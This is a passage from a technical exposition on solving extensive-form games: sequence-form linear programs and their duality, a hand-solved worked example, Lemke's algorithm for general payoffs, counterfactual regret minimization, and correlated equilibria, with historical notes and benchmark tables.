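The inequality uses x ≥ 0, and the last steps use Ex = e. The upward pass produces a u that satisfies all the inequalities, together with a pure strategy that earns u₀. Both are therefore optimal, and the two programs have the same optimal value. This equality holds in general by linear programming duality, but for a single player's forest the pass proves it directly. The pass also produces the smallest possible value at every information set, because each u(I) must be at least as large as every term in its maximum.

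### Turning two problems into one

Player 2 wants the plan y that minimizes player 1's best-response payoff. This problem, min over y of max over x of xᵀAy, is not yet a linear program because one optimization is nested inside another and the objective multiplies the two players' variables.

Replacing the inner maximum by its dual resolves both difficulties. The inner problem becomes a minimization over u, and two nested minimizations merge into one. The products disappear as well, since x has dropped out and Ay is linear in y. Player 2 can now treat y as a variable and solve

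minimize eᵀu subject to Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

For the worked game this means minimizing u₀ subject to one inequality for each sequence of player 1:

| Sequence | Inequality |
|---|---|
| ∅ | u₀ − u(1a) − u(1c) ≥ 2y(∅) |
| L | u(1a) ≥ y(∅) |
| R | u(1a) − u(1b) ≥ 0 |
| RU | u(1b) ≥ 2y(p) + 4y(q) |
| RV | u(1b) ≥ 3y(p) − y(q) |
| C | u(1c) ≥ 2y(∅) + 4y(s) + 10y(t) |
| D | u(1c) ≥ 4y(∅) + 6y(s) + 3y(t) |

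The equations Fy = f are y(∅) = 1, y(p) + y(q) = y(∅) and y(s) + y(t) = y(∅), and all entries of y are non-negative.

Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, a lecture in which students program a solver for Kuhn poker, derives player 1's program in the same way. It starts from the max-min problem and dualizes player 2's minimization:

maximize fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ 0.

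The variables v(2a) and v(2b) are the smallest amounts to which player 2 can hold player 1 from those information sets on, and fᵀv = v₀. In the worked game the constraints on v are:

| Sequence | Inequality |
|---|---|
| ∅ | v₀ − v(2a) − v(2b) ≤ 2x(∅) + x(L) + 2x(C) + 4x(D) |
| p | v(2a) ≤ 2x(RU) + 3x(RV) |
| q | v(2a) ≤ 4x(RU) − x(RV) |
| s | v(2b) ≤ 4x(C) + 6x(D) |
| t | v(2b) ≤ 10x(C) + 3x(D) |

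The two programs are duals of each other. Whenever (u, y) and (v, x) satisfy their respective constraints,

fᵀv = yᵀFᵀv ≤ xᵀAy ≤ xᵀEᵀu = eᵀu.

Player 1's guarantee can therefore never exceed player 2's limit. By the duality theorem, the optimal values are equal, which proves the minimax theorem for these games. Von Neumann and George Dantzig noted this connection in the late 1940s. According to von Stengel, the equilibria are exactly the pairs (x, y) in which x comes from an optimal solution of player 1's program and y from an optimal solution of player 2's. One solver run usually gives both strategies, because common algorithms such as the simplex method compute a dual solution along with the original one.

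### Solving the worked game

This program is small enough to solve by hand. The variables y(p) and y(q) affect only u(1b), and y(s) and y(t) affect only u(1c), so player 2 can choose the two pairs separately.

With y(q) = 1 − y(p), the inequalities for RU and RV become u(1b) ≥ 4 − 2y(p) and u(1b) ≥ 4y(p) − 1. The first bound falls as y(p) grows and the second rises, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal. This happens at y(p) = 5/6, which gives u(1b) = 7/3. Since 7/3 is greater than 1, the inequality for L does not bind, and u(1a) = 7/3 as well.

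With y(t) = 1 − y(s), the inequalities for C and D become u(1c) ≥ 12 − 6y(s) and u(1c) ≥ 7 + 3y(s). These bounds meet at y(s) = 5/9, where u(1c) = 26/3. The root inequality then gives

u₀ = 2 + 7/3 + 26/3 = 13.

Complementary slackness gives player 1's strategy: at an optimal solution, xᵀ(Eᵀu − Ay) = 0. No term in this product is negative, so a sequence can have positive probability only if its inequality holds with equality. The inequality for L has a slack of 7/3 − 1 = 4/3, so x(L) = 0 and player 1 always plays R.

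The same property holds with the players exchanged. All entries of y are positive, so all of player 2's inequalities must hold with equality:

- 2x(RU) + 3x(RV) = 4x(RU) − x(RV), so x(RU) = 2x(RV),
- 4x(C) + 6x(D) = 10x(C) + 3x(D), so x(D) = 2x(C).

Since x(RU) + x(RV) = 1 and x(C) + x(D) = 1, player 1's plan is x = (1, 0, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Player 2's plan is y = (1, 5/6, 1/6, 5/9, 4/9). As a check, v(2a) = 7/3, v(2b) = 16/3 and

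v₀ = 2 + 2 · 1/3 + 4 · 2/3 + 7/3 + 16/3 = 13.

The complete solution is:

| Information set | Behavior | Value in the program | Expected payoff to player 1 on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | R for certain | u = 7/3 | 11⅔ |
| 1b | U 2/3, V 1/3 | u = 7/3 | 11⅔ |
| 1c | C 1/3, D 2/3 | u = 26/3 | 21⅔ |
| 2a | p 5/6, q 1/6 | v = 7/3 | 11⅔ |
| 2b | s 5/9, t 4/9 | v = 16/3 | 26⅔ |

The last column shows each value divided by the probability of arrival, which is 0.4 for 1c and 0.2 for the others. The values at 1c and 2b differ because 1c also covers branch 2, where player 2 never moves. In player 1's program, the payoffs from branch 2 appear directly in the root inequality.

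The equilibrium is unique. The bounds in each of player 2's pairs cross at a single point, which determines y, and complementary slackness with this y then determines x.

### Checking the result against the normal form

Independent choices at 1b and 1c turn player 1's behavior strategy into a mixed strategy that plays RUC with probability 2/9, RUD with 4/9, RVC with 1/9 and RVD with 2/9. Against the column ps of the reduced normal form it earns

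(2 · 10 + 4 · 14 + 1 · 11 + 2 · 15) / 9 = 117/9 = 13.

The columns pt, qs and qt also give 117/9, so player 1 secures 13 whatever player 2 does.

Player 2's strategy plays ps, pt, qs and qt with probabilities 25/54, 20/54, 5/54 and 4/54. The payoffs of the six rows against it are:

| L∗C | L∗D | RUC | RUD | RVC | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11⅔ | 11⅔ | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

No row gives a payoff above 13, so 13 is the value of the game. The rows that begin with L give 4/3 less, which is the slack in the inequality for L.

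### Judging a proposed solution

Anyone can test a pair of plans (x, y) without knowing how it was found. One upward pass over player 1's forest computes b₁, the most that player 1 can earn against y. A second pass, over player 2's forest with minima in place of maxima, computes b₂, the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 when player 1 plays x. The value of the game lies between b₂ and b₁.

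The pair is an equilibrium exactly when b₁ = b₂. Otherwise, the gap b₁ − b₂ is the sum of what player 1 and player 2 could each gain by switching to a best response. Three pairs of strategies for the worked game illustrate the test:

| Proposed pair | xᵀAy | b₂ | b₁ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action with probability ½ | 12.25 | 11.25 | 14 | 2.75 |
| L∗D against ps | 13 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| The solution, rounded to two decimals | 13.00 | 12.98 | 13.02 | 0.04 |

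L∗D against ps gives a payoff equal to the value of the game, but the pair is far from an equilibrium. Player 1 could get 15 by switching to RVD, and player 2 could reduce player 1's payoff to 10 by switching to pt. A payoff equal to the value therefore does not show that a pair is an equilibrium. The rounded solution is not an exact equilibrium, but neither player can gain more than about 0.02 by deviating.

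Each pass takes one multiplication by A or its transpose and one visit to every sequence, so checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one. The check also catches a faulty solver or a wrong sign in the dual variables, provided that the matrices are right. An error in A can go undetected because the program and the check both use A. For instance, if the walk skipped the leaf at which chance ends the game, the solver would find the correct strategies with a value of 11, and both passes would also give 11. Calculating one payoff directly from the tree, such as the 10 for RUC against ps, reveals the mistake.

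A gap of zero means the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium can include poor choices at information sets that play never reaches. Suppose the leaf after L had a payoff of 15 instead of 5, so that its entry in A were 3. Player 1 would then always play L, and the value of the game would be 13⅔. Any y(p) between ½ and 1 would be optimal for player 2, because R would never be worth more than L in that range.

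If player 1 played R by mistake, however, player 1 could earn 15 in branch 1 against y(p) = ½ but only 11⅔ against y(p) = 5/6. Nothing in the program favors 5/6. The program does not fix u(1b) either, which can take any value from player 1's true best value there up to 3. Running the upward pass on the computed y gives the true values.

### How large the program is

In a game tree with n nodes, the two players together have at most n + 1 sequences, since each non-empty sequence ends with an edge of its own. E and F together have one non-zero entry for each sequence and one for each information set, and A has at most one for each leaf. There are at most n information sets and leaves combined, so the three matrices have at most 2n + 1 non-zero entries in total. The worked game has 10 + 7 + 12 = 29, and the bound is 43.

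This proves the size theorem, which von Stengel attributes to Romanovskii and to his own 1996 work: *the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall are the solutions of a linear program whose size is linear in the size of the game tree.* Any linear program can be solved in polynomial time, so the theorem gives a polynomial-time method for these games. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games (2025)* notes that researchers often call this method the sequence form LP algorithm.

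In practice, the size of a game to be solved is measured by its number of sequences and its number of non-zero payoff entries. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses these numbers to express the computational complexity of linear programming and of a single step of the common iterative algorithms.

Small games do not benefit from the sequence form. For the worked game, player 2's program has nine variables and ten constraints besides y ≥ 0, while the corresponding program for the reduced normal form has five variables (four column probabilities and the value) and seven constraints. In Kuhn poker, the sequence form is already smaller. The reduced normal form in Farina's lecture is a 27 by 64 table with 1,728 entries, while the sequence form needs only 30, one for each combination of the six possible deals and five ways for the betting to end. When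 Kuhn poker is played with thirteen ranks, the sequence form has 780 payoff entries and the reduced normal form has about 107 trillion.

The crossover depends on the game and on the method. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, measured it with a pivoting algorithm that works on both representations. Their games were binary trees in which the players alternate and each player sees all earlier moves except the opponent's latest one. The two players had independent random payoffs, so these games were not zero-sum, but the players' sequences and strategies do not depend on the payoffs. Average computing times on a 400 MHz Pentium were:

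| Depth | Nodes | Reduced strategies (players 1 and 2) | Sequences (players 1 and 2) | Reduced normal form | Sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 16 and 8 | 23 and 11 | 0.017 s | 0.142 s |
| 6 | 127 | 16 and 128 | 23 and 43 | 0.71 s | 0.89 s |
| 7 | 255 | 256 and 128 | 87 and 43 | 25.4 s | 6.0 s |
| 8 | 511 | 256 and 32,768 | 87 and 171 | too large to store | 49.8 s |
| 9 | 1,023 | 65,536 and 32,768 | 343 and 171 | too large to store | 464.3 s |

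At depth 5 the reduced normal form was about eight times faster than the sequence form, and at depth 6 the two took nearly the same time. The normal form needs fewer steps, an average of 14.8 at depth 6 against 94.1 for the sequence form, because one step can change a whole strategy, whereas a step in the sequence form changes a single choice. As the table grows, the time each step takes outweighs the benefit of needing fewer steps.

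The absolute times are a poor guide to how long a zero-sum game takes to solve on a current computer. The program used exact arithmetic because its algorithm is unstable with ordinary rounding. Von Stengel and colleagues point out that good implementations of the simplex method do not need exact arithmetic and run faster on larger zero-sum games.

Newer experiments show the same pattern. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) compares the two representations on 20 random games for each combination of settings. The sequence form needed fewer variables in all but one combination, and its advantage grew with the size of the game.

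### Who found the method

The linear program combines two ideas from 1953. Abraham Charnes studied matrix games in which linear constraints restrict the players' mixed strategies, and showed how to solve the zero-sum case by linear programming. Kuhn introduced the notion of perfect recall. The sequence form connects the two by turning a game tree with perfect recall into a game of the kind Charnes solved, without constructing the normal form first.

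Romanovsky (1962; also transliterated Romanovskii), in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, constructs a constrained matrix game equivalent to the sequence form. A Soviet journal received the paper in December 1961, which may explain why some later accounts date the result to that year. Elena Yanovskaya weakened the assumption of perfect recall in 1970. According to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked both publications for decades.

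Western researchers reached the same idea by other routes. In 1988 Reinhard Selten defined strategy spaces and payoffs in terms of sequences to exploit their linearity, but did not use them for computation. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave the first algorithm, apart from Romanovskii's result, that finds a max-min behavior strategy in polynomial time if both players have perfect recall.

Koller and Megiddo used sequences for only one player and kept pure strategies for the other, with one inequality for each pure strategy. In the worked game, player 1 would choose x and a guaranteed payoff w subject to four inequalities, one for each of ps, pt, qs and qt. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

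Their algorithm still runs in polynomial time, because the ellipsoid method for linear programming doesn't need the full list of inequalities. It needs only a subroutine that takes a proposed x and w and returns a violated inequality if there is one. The subroutine can compute the opponent's best response to x from the game tree. If that response holds player 1's expected payoff below w, its inequality is violated.

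*Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) describes both players by sequences. The variables v(2a) and v(2b) then replace the list of pure strategies, and an ordinary solver can handle the complete program. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel had already presented the joint method in the 1994 conference paper that contains the worked game. Their *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two-person games* (1996) treats general payoffs.

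*Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* cites both Romanovskii and von Stengel for the sequence form, but only von Stengel for the payoff formula xᵀAy and the fact that equilibria are its saddle points. Von Stengel himself credits Romanovskii with first proving the result for zero-sum games.

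## Choosing a method for larger games, general payoffs and more players

The linear program works for two-player zero-sum games whose matrices fit in a solver's memory. If the game is not zero-sum, finding an equilibrium becomes a complementarity problem. If the game is too large, iterative methods that work directly on the forest of sequences can replace the solver. With three or more players, a Nash equilibrium is harder to compute, and a correlated equilibrium is often the more practical goal.

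### Two players with general payoffs

If each leaf has a separate payoff for each player, the tree walk fills two matrices, A for player 1 and B for player 2, and the expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy. A zero-sum game is the special case B = −A.

In an equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response to the other's. Each best-response problem has its own dual variables, u for player 1 and v for player 2, and its own slacks:

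r = Eᵀu − Ay, s = Fᵀv − Bᵀx.

The plans x and y form an equilibrium exactly when some u and v satisfy

Ex = e, Fy = f, x, y, r, s ≥ 0, xᵀr = 0, yᵀs = 0.

The last two conditions are complementary slackness, now for both players at once. All other conditions are linear, so this is a linear complementarity problem.

Multiplying out the slacks shows why a linear program no longer suffices:

xᵀr + yᵀs = eᵀu + fᵀv − xᵀ(A + B)y.

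The left side is never negative, and equilibria are the points where it equals zero. In a zero-sum game, A + B = 0, so the right side is linear and a linear program can minimize it. With general payoffs, the last term multiplies one player's variables by the other's.

Von Stengel and colleagues illustrate the problem with the following game, shown here with different labels. Each leaf lists player 1's payoff first.

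```
player 1 at 1m
├─ L: player 2 at 2m
│     ├─ a: (11, 3)
│     └─ b: (3, 0)
└─ R: player 1 at 1n
      ├─ G: chance
      │     ├─ 0.5: player 2 at 2m
      │     │       ├─ a: (0, 0)
      │     │       └─ b: (0, 10)
      │     └─ 0.5: player 2 at 2n
      │             ├─ c: (0, 4)
      │             └─ d: (24, 0)
      └─ H: player 2 at 2n
            ├─ c: (6, 0)
            └─ d: (0, 1)
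```

It has equilibria with three different pairs of payoffs:

| x(L) | x(RG) | x(RH) | y(a) | y(c) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 and 3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 and 7/3 |
| 5/14 | 3/14 | 3/7 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 4 and 3/2 |

A zero-sum game has one value, whichever equilibrium the solver finds. Here the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal to both players.

### Lemke's algorithm

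Carlton Lemke published an algorithm for linear complementarity problems in 1965, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel applied it to the sequence form in 1996. The version of von Stengel and colleagues lets the user choose a starting pair of plans (p, q). It adds a variable z₀, which is 1 at the start and 0 at the end. In between, the current plans are

x̄ = z₀p + (1 − z₀)x*, ȳ = z₀q + (1 − z₀)y*,

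where x* is player 1's best response to ȳ, and y* is player 2's to x̄. Each player therefore behaves as if the opponent used the starting plan with probability z₀. When z₀ reaches 0, the plans are best responses to each other.

The algorithm moves along a path of straight segments. On each segment it changes the variables until one of them, a probability or a slack, becomes zero. It then lets the partner of that variable increase: the slack if a probability has vanished, or the probability if a slack has vanished. In the example, let p give L, RG and RH the probabilities 3/10, 7/20 and 7/20, and let q give a and c the probability 1/3 each. Player 1's best response to q is RG, and player 2's best response to p is b and c. The path has five segments:

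1. z₀ falls from 1 to 9/16, where L becomes as good as RG for player 1.
2. Player 1 shifts weight from RG to L while z₀ stays fixed, until a becomes as good as b for player 2.
3. z₀ rises to 60/77, where RG drops out of player 1's best response.
4. Player 2 shifts weight from b to a while z₀ stays fixed, until b drops out.
5. z₀ falls to 0, and the path ends at the equilibrium with L, a and c.

The increase of z₀ on the third segment is essential. A method that only ever lowered z₀ would get stuck at 9/16.

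If q instead assigns probability 1/8 to a, the path ends at the equilibrium with payoffs 4 and 7/3. No path of this kind ends at the equilibrium with payoffs 4 and 3/2, but the algorithm can reach it from another equilibrium. It starts at the equilibrium with payoffs 4 and 7/3, raises z₀ from 0 using the original p and q, and follows the path until z₀ returns to 0.

The algorithm always ends at an exact equilibrium if it breaks ties by a consistent rule. If the starting plans give every sequence positive probability, the equilibrium is also normal-form perfect, which in a two-player game means that neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Ties are unavoidable in game trees. For instance, when player 1 plays L, play never reaches 2n, so d has zero probability and zero slack. Recognizing such ties reliably requires exact arithmetic.

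Some specially constructed games have paths with exponentially many steps. Computing an equilibrium takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games but is PPAD-complete in two-player games with general payoffs, according to earlier results summarized in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026). PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists at the end of a path, but the path may be exponentially long. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in the class in polynomial time, which researchers consider unlikely.

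### The 2002 experiments

In practice the paths are much shorter than in the worst case. The experiments that compared computing times for the sequence form and the reduced normal form also measured path lengths. Von Stengel and colleagues generated 100 games at most depths, 20 at depth 8 and 10 at depth 9, with random integer payoffs from 1 to 100. They solved each game from 100 starting points. One was uniform play, with equal probability on all actions, and the other 99 were random behavior strategies. "Size" in the table is the dimension of the complementarity problem.

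| Depth | Size, reduced normal form | Size, sequence form | Steps, sequence form | Equilibria found per game | Distinct outcomes per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 52 | 45.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 146 | 100 | 94.1 | 16.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 386 | 196 | 191.8 | 44.2 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 33,026 | 388 | 397.6 | 84.3 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 98,306 | 772 | 983.8 | 98.9 | 22.4 |

With the sequence form, the number of steps stays close to the size of the problem. Each step takes longer as the tree grows, partly because the exact numbers have more digits, and doubling the tree multiplies the computing time by about eight. A tree of 100,000 nodes, about a hundred times larger than those at depth 9, would take about a million times longer. Depth 9 took 464 seconds on the 400 MHz machine, so the larger tree would take almost 15 years. A processor eight times faster could solve trees only about twice as large in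 the same time.

At depth 9, almost every starting point led to a different equilibrium. Many of these equilibria differed only at information sets that play never reached, but a game still had 22.4 distinct outcomes on average. Looking for other equilibria from random starting points therefore takes little computation, but it does not show whether all of them have been found. Listing all equilibria is infeasible at these sizes because the computation required grows exponentially.

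### Very large zero-sum games: regret at each information set

A linear-programming solver has to factorize large matrices, and the factors can take far more memory than the matrices themselves. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids this factorization. It stores two running totals for each sequence and improves both players' strategies over many simulated rounds.

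Suppose the players use the plans x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T in T rounds. Player 1's regret is the amount by which the best fixed plan would have outperformed the plans actually used:

max over x of Σ (x − xₜ)ᵀAyₜ.

Player 2's regret is the corresponding amount that player 2 could have avoided paying. The sum of the two regrets, divided by T, equals the gap b₁ − b₂ of the two players' average plans. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the average plans approach an equilibrium.

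A plan has exponentially many pure alternatives, so tracking regret for each one is impossible. CFR instead tracks a local regret for each action. Let β be player 1's current behavior strategy, x its plan and g = Ay the payoff vector against the opponent's current plan. The algorithm works up the forest and computes

q(I, a) = g(I, a) + Σ V(J), V(I) = Σ β(a) q(I, a),

where the first sum runs over the information sets J with σ(J) = (I, a) and the second over the actions at I. The best-response pass takes the maximum over the actions where V takes their average. The value V(I) is called counterfactual because it includes the probabilities of chance and the opponent but leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I. The local regret of an action is ρ(I, a) = q(I, a) − V(I).

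For every plan x′ of player 1, the local regrets account exactly for the gain from switching to x′:

x′ᵀg − xᵀg = Σ x′(σ(I)a) ρ(I, a),

where the sum runs over all information sets and actions. To see this, insert the definition of ρ. If J is not a root information set, V(J) occurs twice. It appears with a plus sign in the value of its parent sequence, with weight x′(σ(J)). It also appears with a minus sign at J itself, where the weights of the actions add up to x′(σ(J)) by the constraint at J. The two terms cancel. Only the values of the root information sets remain, and together with g(∅) they make up player 1's current payoff xᵀg.

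The cancellation works because of the forest property, that every information set has exactly one parent sequence. No entry of x′ exceeds 1, so a player's total regret is at most the sum, over all information sets, of the largest positive local total. Keeping each local total small therefore keeps the player's total regret small. *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* derives the same algorithm from the top down, where each information set that extends the polytope adds at most its own local regret to the total.

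At each information set, CFR usually applies regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. The player chooses actions in proportion to their positive total regrets, or uniformly if no total is positive. In round 1 of the worked game, both players play every action with probability ½, and player 1 has the payoff vector from the best-response example. At 1b, U is worth 3 and V is worth 1, so the average is 2 and the regrets are 1 and −1. Applying the rule at every information set, player 1 plays RUC and player 2 plays qs in round 2.

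| Information set | Action | Regret, round 1 | Regret, round 2 | Total | Probability in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | L | −0.5 | −3 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 1a | R | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1b | U | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1b | V | −1 | −5 | −6 | 0 |
| 1c | C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1/16 |
| 1c | D | −0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 15/16 |
| 2a | p | −0.25 | 2 | 1.75 | 7/8 |
| 2a | q | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1/8 |
| 2b | s | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
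| 2b | t | −0.75 | −6 | −6.75 | 0 |

In round 1, the best response RUC would have gained 14 − 12.25 = 1.75, the sum of the local regrets for R, U and C (0.5 + 1 + 0.25). After two rounds, player 1's regret is 0.5 + 1 + 3.75 = 5.25 and player 2's is 1.75 + 0.75 = 2.5. The gap of the average plans is (5.25 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.875, up from 2.75 after round 1. The gap can grow in early rounds because the guarantee concerns the long run.

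After T rounds of regret matching, the gap is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. According to *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2019), the constant grows at worst in proportion to the number of information sets, and in many games of interest roughly with the square root of that number.

Several variants perform much better than the basic algorithm. Some sample part of the tree in each round instead of visiting all of it. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly early can quickly come back into use. Algorithms of this family produced the largest known solutions. In 2015, for example, Michael Bowling and colleagues used one to solve heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁷ states.

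### Distance functions along the forest

First-order methods use the same payoff vector g but take a smoother step. In each round, the player maximizes the payoff minus a penalty for moving away from the current plan. The penalty must be cheap to compute on the polytope of plans. Samid Hoda and colleagues solved this problem in 2010 by giving each information set a distance function of its own and scaling it by the parent's probability:

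maximize xᵀg − (1/η) Σ w(I) x(σ(I)) D(β(I), βₜ(I)).

Here β(I) is the distribution that x gives at I, βₜ(I) is the current distribution, w(I) is a positive weight and η is the step size. A common choice for D is the relative entropy Σ β(a) log(β(a)/βₜ(a)), which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Scaling by x(σ(I)) lets the problem fall apart along the forest. Everything that happens from I onward carries the factor x(σ(I)), so the best distribution at I does not depend on that factor. The algorithm starts at the ends of the forest and sets

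β(a) proportional to βₜ(a) · exp(η q(a) / w(I)),

where q(a) is g(I, a) plus the values passed up from the information sets that follow. It then passes the value

(w(I)/η) · log Σ βₜ(a) exp(η q(a) / w(I))

to the parent sequence. This value lies between the average that CFR uses and the maximum that a best response uses.

Suppose every action in the worked game has probability ½, and η and all weights are 1. At 1b the values are 3 and 1, so U receives probability 0.88 and the value passed up to 1a is 2.43. R is therefore worth 2.43 at 1a and L is worth 1, so R receives probability 0.81. At 1c, C receives 0.62. The best response would switch to RUC in one step, as CFR does in round 2.

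Accelerated versions of these methods shrink the gap in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred. Davis and colleagues still preferred CFR in 2019. The best bound for accelerated methods grew with the square of the number of information sets and, in the worst case, exponentially with the depth of the tree. Sampling helped CFR more than it helped accelerated methods, and CFR+ often converged faster than 1/T at first. Optimistic versions of CFR, which use a prediction of the next payoff vector, also achieve the 1/T rate in theory.

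Some programs can compute a best response quickly but cannot solve the penalized problem. For this case, Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023), in *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*, approximate each penalized step with a series of best responses, on the order of log t of them in round t. After N best responses in total, the gap is of order (log N)/N, compared with 1/√N for the best earlier methods of this type. The analysis depends on a geometric constant of the polytope that could have been tiny, but Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that it is at least 1/√n for a player with n sequences.

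All these methods mostly multiply sparse matrices by vectors and pass values up the forest, where information sets in separate branches do not depend on one another. Graphics processors handle this work well. They can also help solve the linear program itself, because PDLP, a first-order solver for general linear programs, relies on the same kind of multiplication and has versions for graphics processors.

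### When to stop using a linear-programming solver

Davis and colleagues compared a linear programming solver with CFR on a security game in which an evader tries to cross a grid without meeting a patroller. Each move fails with probability 0.1, and the players observe only their own actions and positions. The patroller must also return to base by the end, with only a small probability of failure allowed. This condition is linear in the patroller's plan, so it adds only one row to the linear program. CFR cannot handle it directly, so Davis and colleagues penalize the patroller for violating the condition and increase the penalty as long as the violation persists.

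The simplex solver in CPLEX 12.7.1 computed the exact benchmark. With strategies of about 6,000 entries, CFR was already significantly faster if a small error was acceptable. On the next larger grid, the solver was slower than CFR even at a precision of 0.001. With about 25,000 entries, the solver took more than ten times as long as CFR at high precision. Allowing the solver a larger error made it slower.

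These crossover points depend on the game. CFR had a smaller problem to solve because it treated positions with different histories as the same information set, which is valid in this game but not in general. Without the return condition, double oracle methods, which start with a few sequences and add best responses as needed, beat the full linear program.

A solver remains the better choice for games with a few thousand sequences, or when the user needs an exact solution. Exact optimization has also worked on larger games in favorable cases. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, report that AI researchers had used the sequence-form program to construct strategies for poker games with millions of information sets.

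### Three or more players

With more players, each player i still has a plan xᵢ that satisfies linear constraints read off that player's forest. Player i's expected payoff is

Σ c(z) wᵢ(z) ∏ xⱼ(σⱼ(z)),

where the sum runs over the leaves z, wᵢ(z) is player i's payoff there, and the product runs over all players j. If the other plans are fixed, the payoff is linear in xᵢ, so the upward pass still computes a best response and can still test a proposed equilibrium.

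With three players, player 1's slacks contain products of the plans of players 2 and 3. The equilibrium conditions other than complementarity are then no longer all linear, so Lemke's algorithm does not apply. Equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even if all payoffs are whole numbers. According to the summary by Anagnostides and colleagues, finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as computing exact fixed points of certain algebraic functions.

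Assuming that the payoffs add up to zero does not make three-player games easier to solve in general than two-player games with general payoffs. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who never moves and receives minus the sum of the other payoffs.

CFR still runs with several players, and each player's regret becomes small relative to the number of rounds, but the average plans need not approach a Nash equilibrium. Farina and colleagues point to variants of CFR whose play converges to a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which each player must decide in advance whether to follow all of a mediator's recommendations.

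### Correlated equilibrium on pairs of sequences

A mediator can coordinate players who would otherwise randomize independently. Von Stengel and Françoise Forges adapted this idea to game trees in 2008 as the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The mediator secretly draws a recommended action for every information set and reveals each recommendation only when play reaches that set. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations. The scheme is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying.

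For two players and no chance moves, a correlation plan ξ describes the mediator. Its entry ξ(σ₁, σ₂) is the probability that the recommendations contain all moves of σ₁ and σ₂. If the players randomized independently, this entry would be x(σ₁) · y(σ₂). In general, ξ ≥ 0 must satisfy ξ(∅, ∅) = 1 and

Σ ξ(σ(I)a, σ₂) = ξ(σ(I), σ₂)

for each information set I of player 1, with the sum over the actions at I, and the same equations with the players exchanged. These are the constraints of a realization plan, repeated for each sequence of the opponent. Only relevant pairs need an entry, meaning pairs in which one sequence is empty or some path from the root passes through the information sets at which both sequences end.

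The upward pass can also test whether player 1 should obey the mediator. Suppose the mediator recommends a at I. The entries ξ(σ(I)a, σ₂) then replace the opponent's plan y, and a pass over the part of the forest that starts at I gives the most that player 1 can earn by disobeying and receiving no further recommendations. This must not exceed what player 1 earns by obeying.

The equations of ξ do not form a forest, because one entry can appear in equations of both players. Suppose player 1 has one information set with actions 1 and 2, and player 2 has two parallel information sets, one with actions 1 and 2 and another with actions 3 and 4. We can split ξ(∅, ∅) between player 1's actions and then split each part at both of player 2's information sets. The remaining entries are sums of these. If we start with player 2's actions and split the entry for each one independently between player 1's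 actions, we generally violate ξ(1, 1) + ξ(1, 2) = ξ(1, 3) + ξ(1, 4). *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* proves that a workable order always exists in two-player games without chance moves and uses it to build an algorithm similar to CFR.

Its test game was a small version of Battleship on a board of three by two squares, where each player has one ship:

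| Shots per player | Ship length | Sequences (players 1 and 2) | Relevant pairs | Gurobi, a commercial solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15,000 and 47,000 | 3.89 million | solved |
| 4 | 1 | 145,000 and 306,000 | 26.4 million | out of memory |
| 4 | 2 | 970,000 and 2.27 million | 111 million | out of memory |

The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory. Gurobi would need more than 500 gigabytes for the largest instance, but the regret-based algorithm used at most 2 gigabytes. In the smallest instance, Gurobi's barrier method converged faster after a long preparation phase.

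In games with chance moves, finding the best correlated equilibrium for a given objective, such as the sum of payoffs, is computationally hard even for two players. Finding some correlated equilibrium is easier. Farina and colleagues give learning rules that take polynomial time per round for any number of players, with or without chance moves. With high probability, the players' combined record of play after T rounds is an approximate extensive-form correlated equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T.

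### Equilibria that punish mistakes

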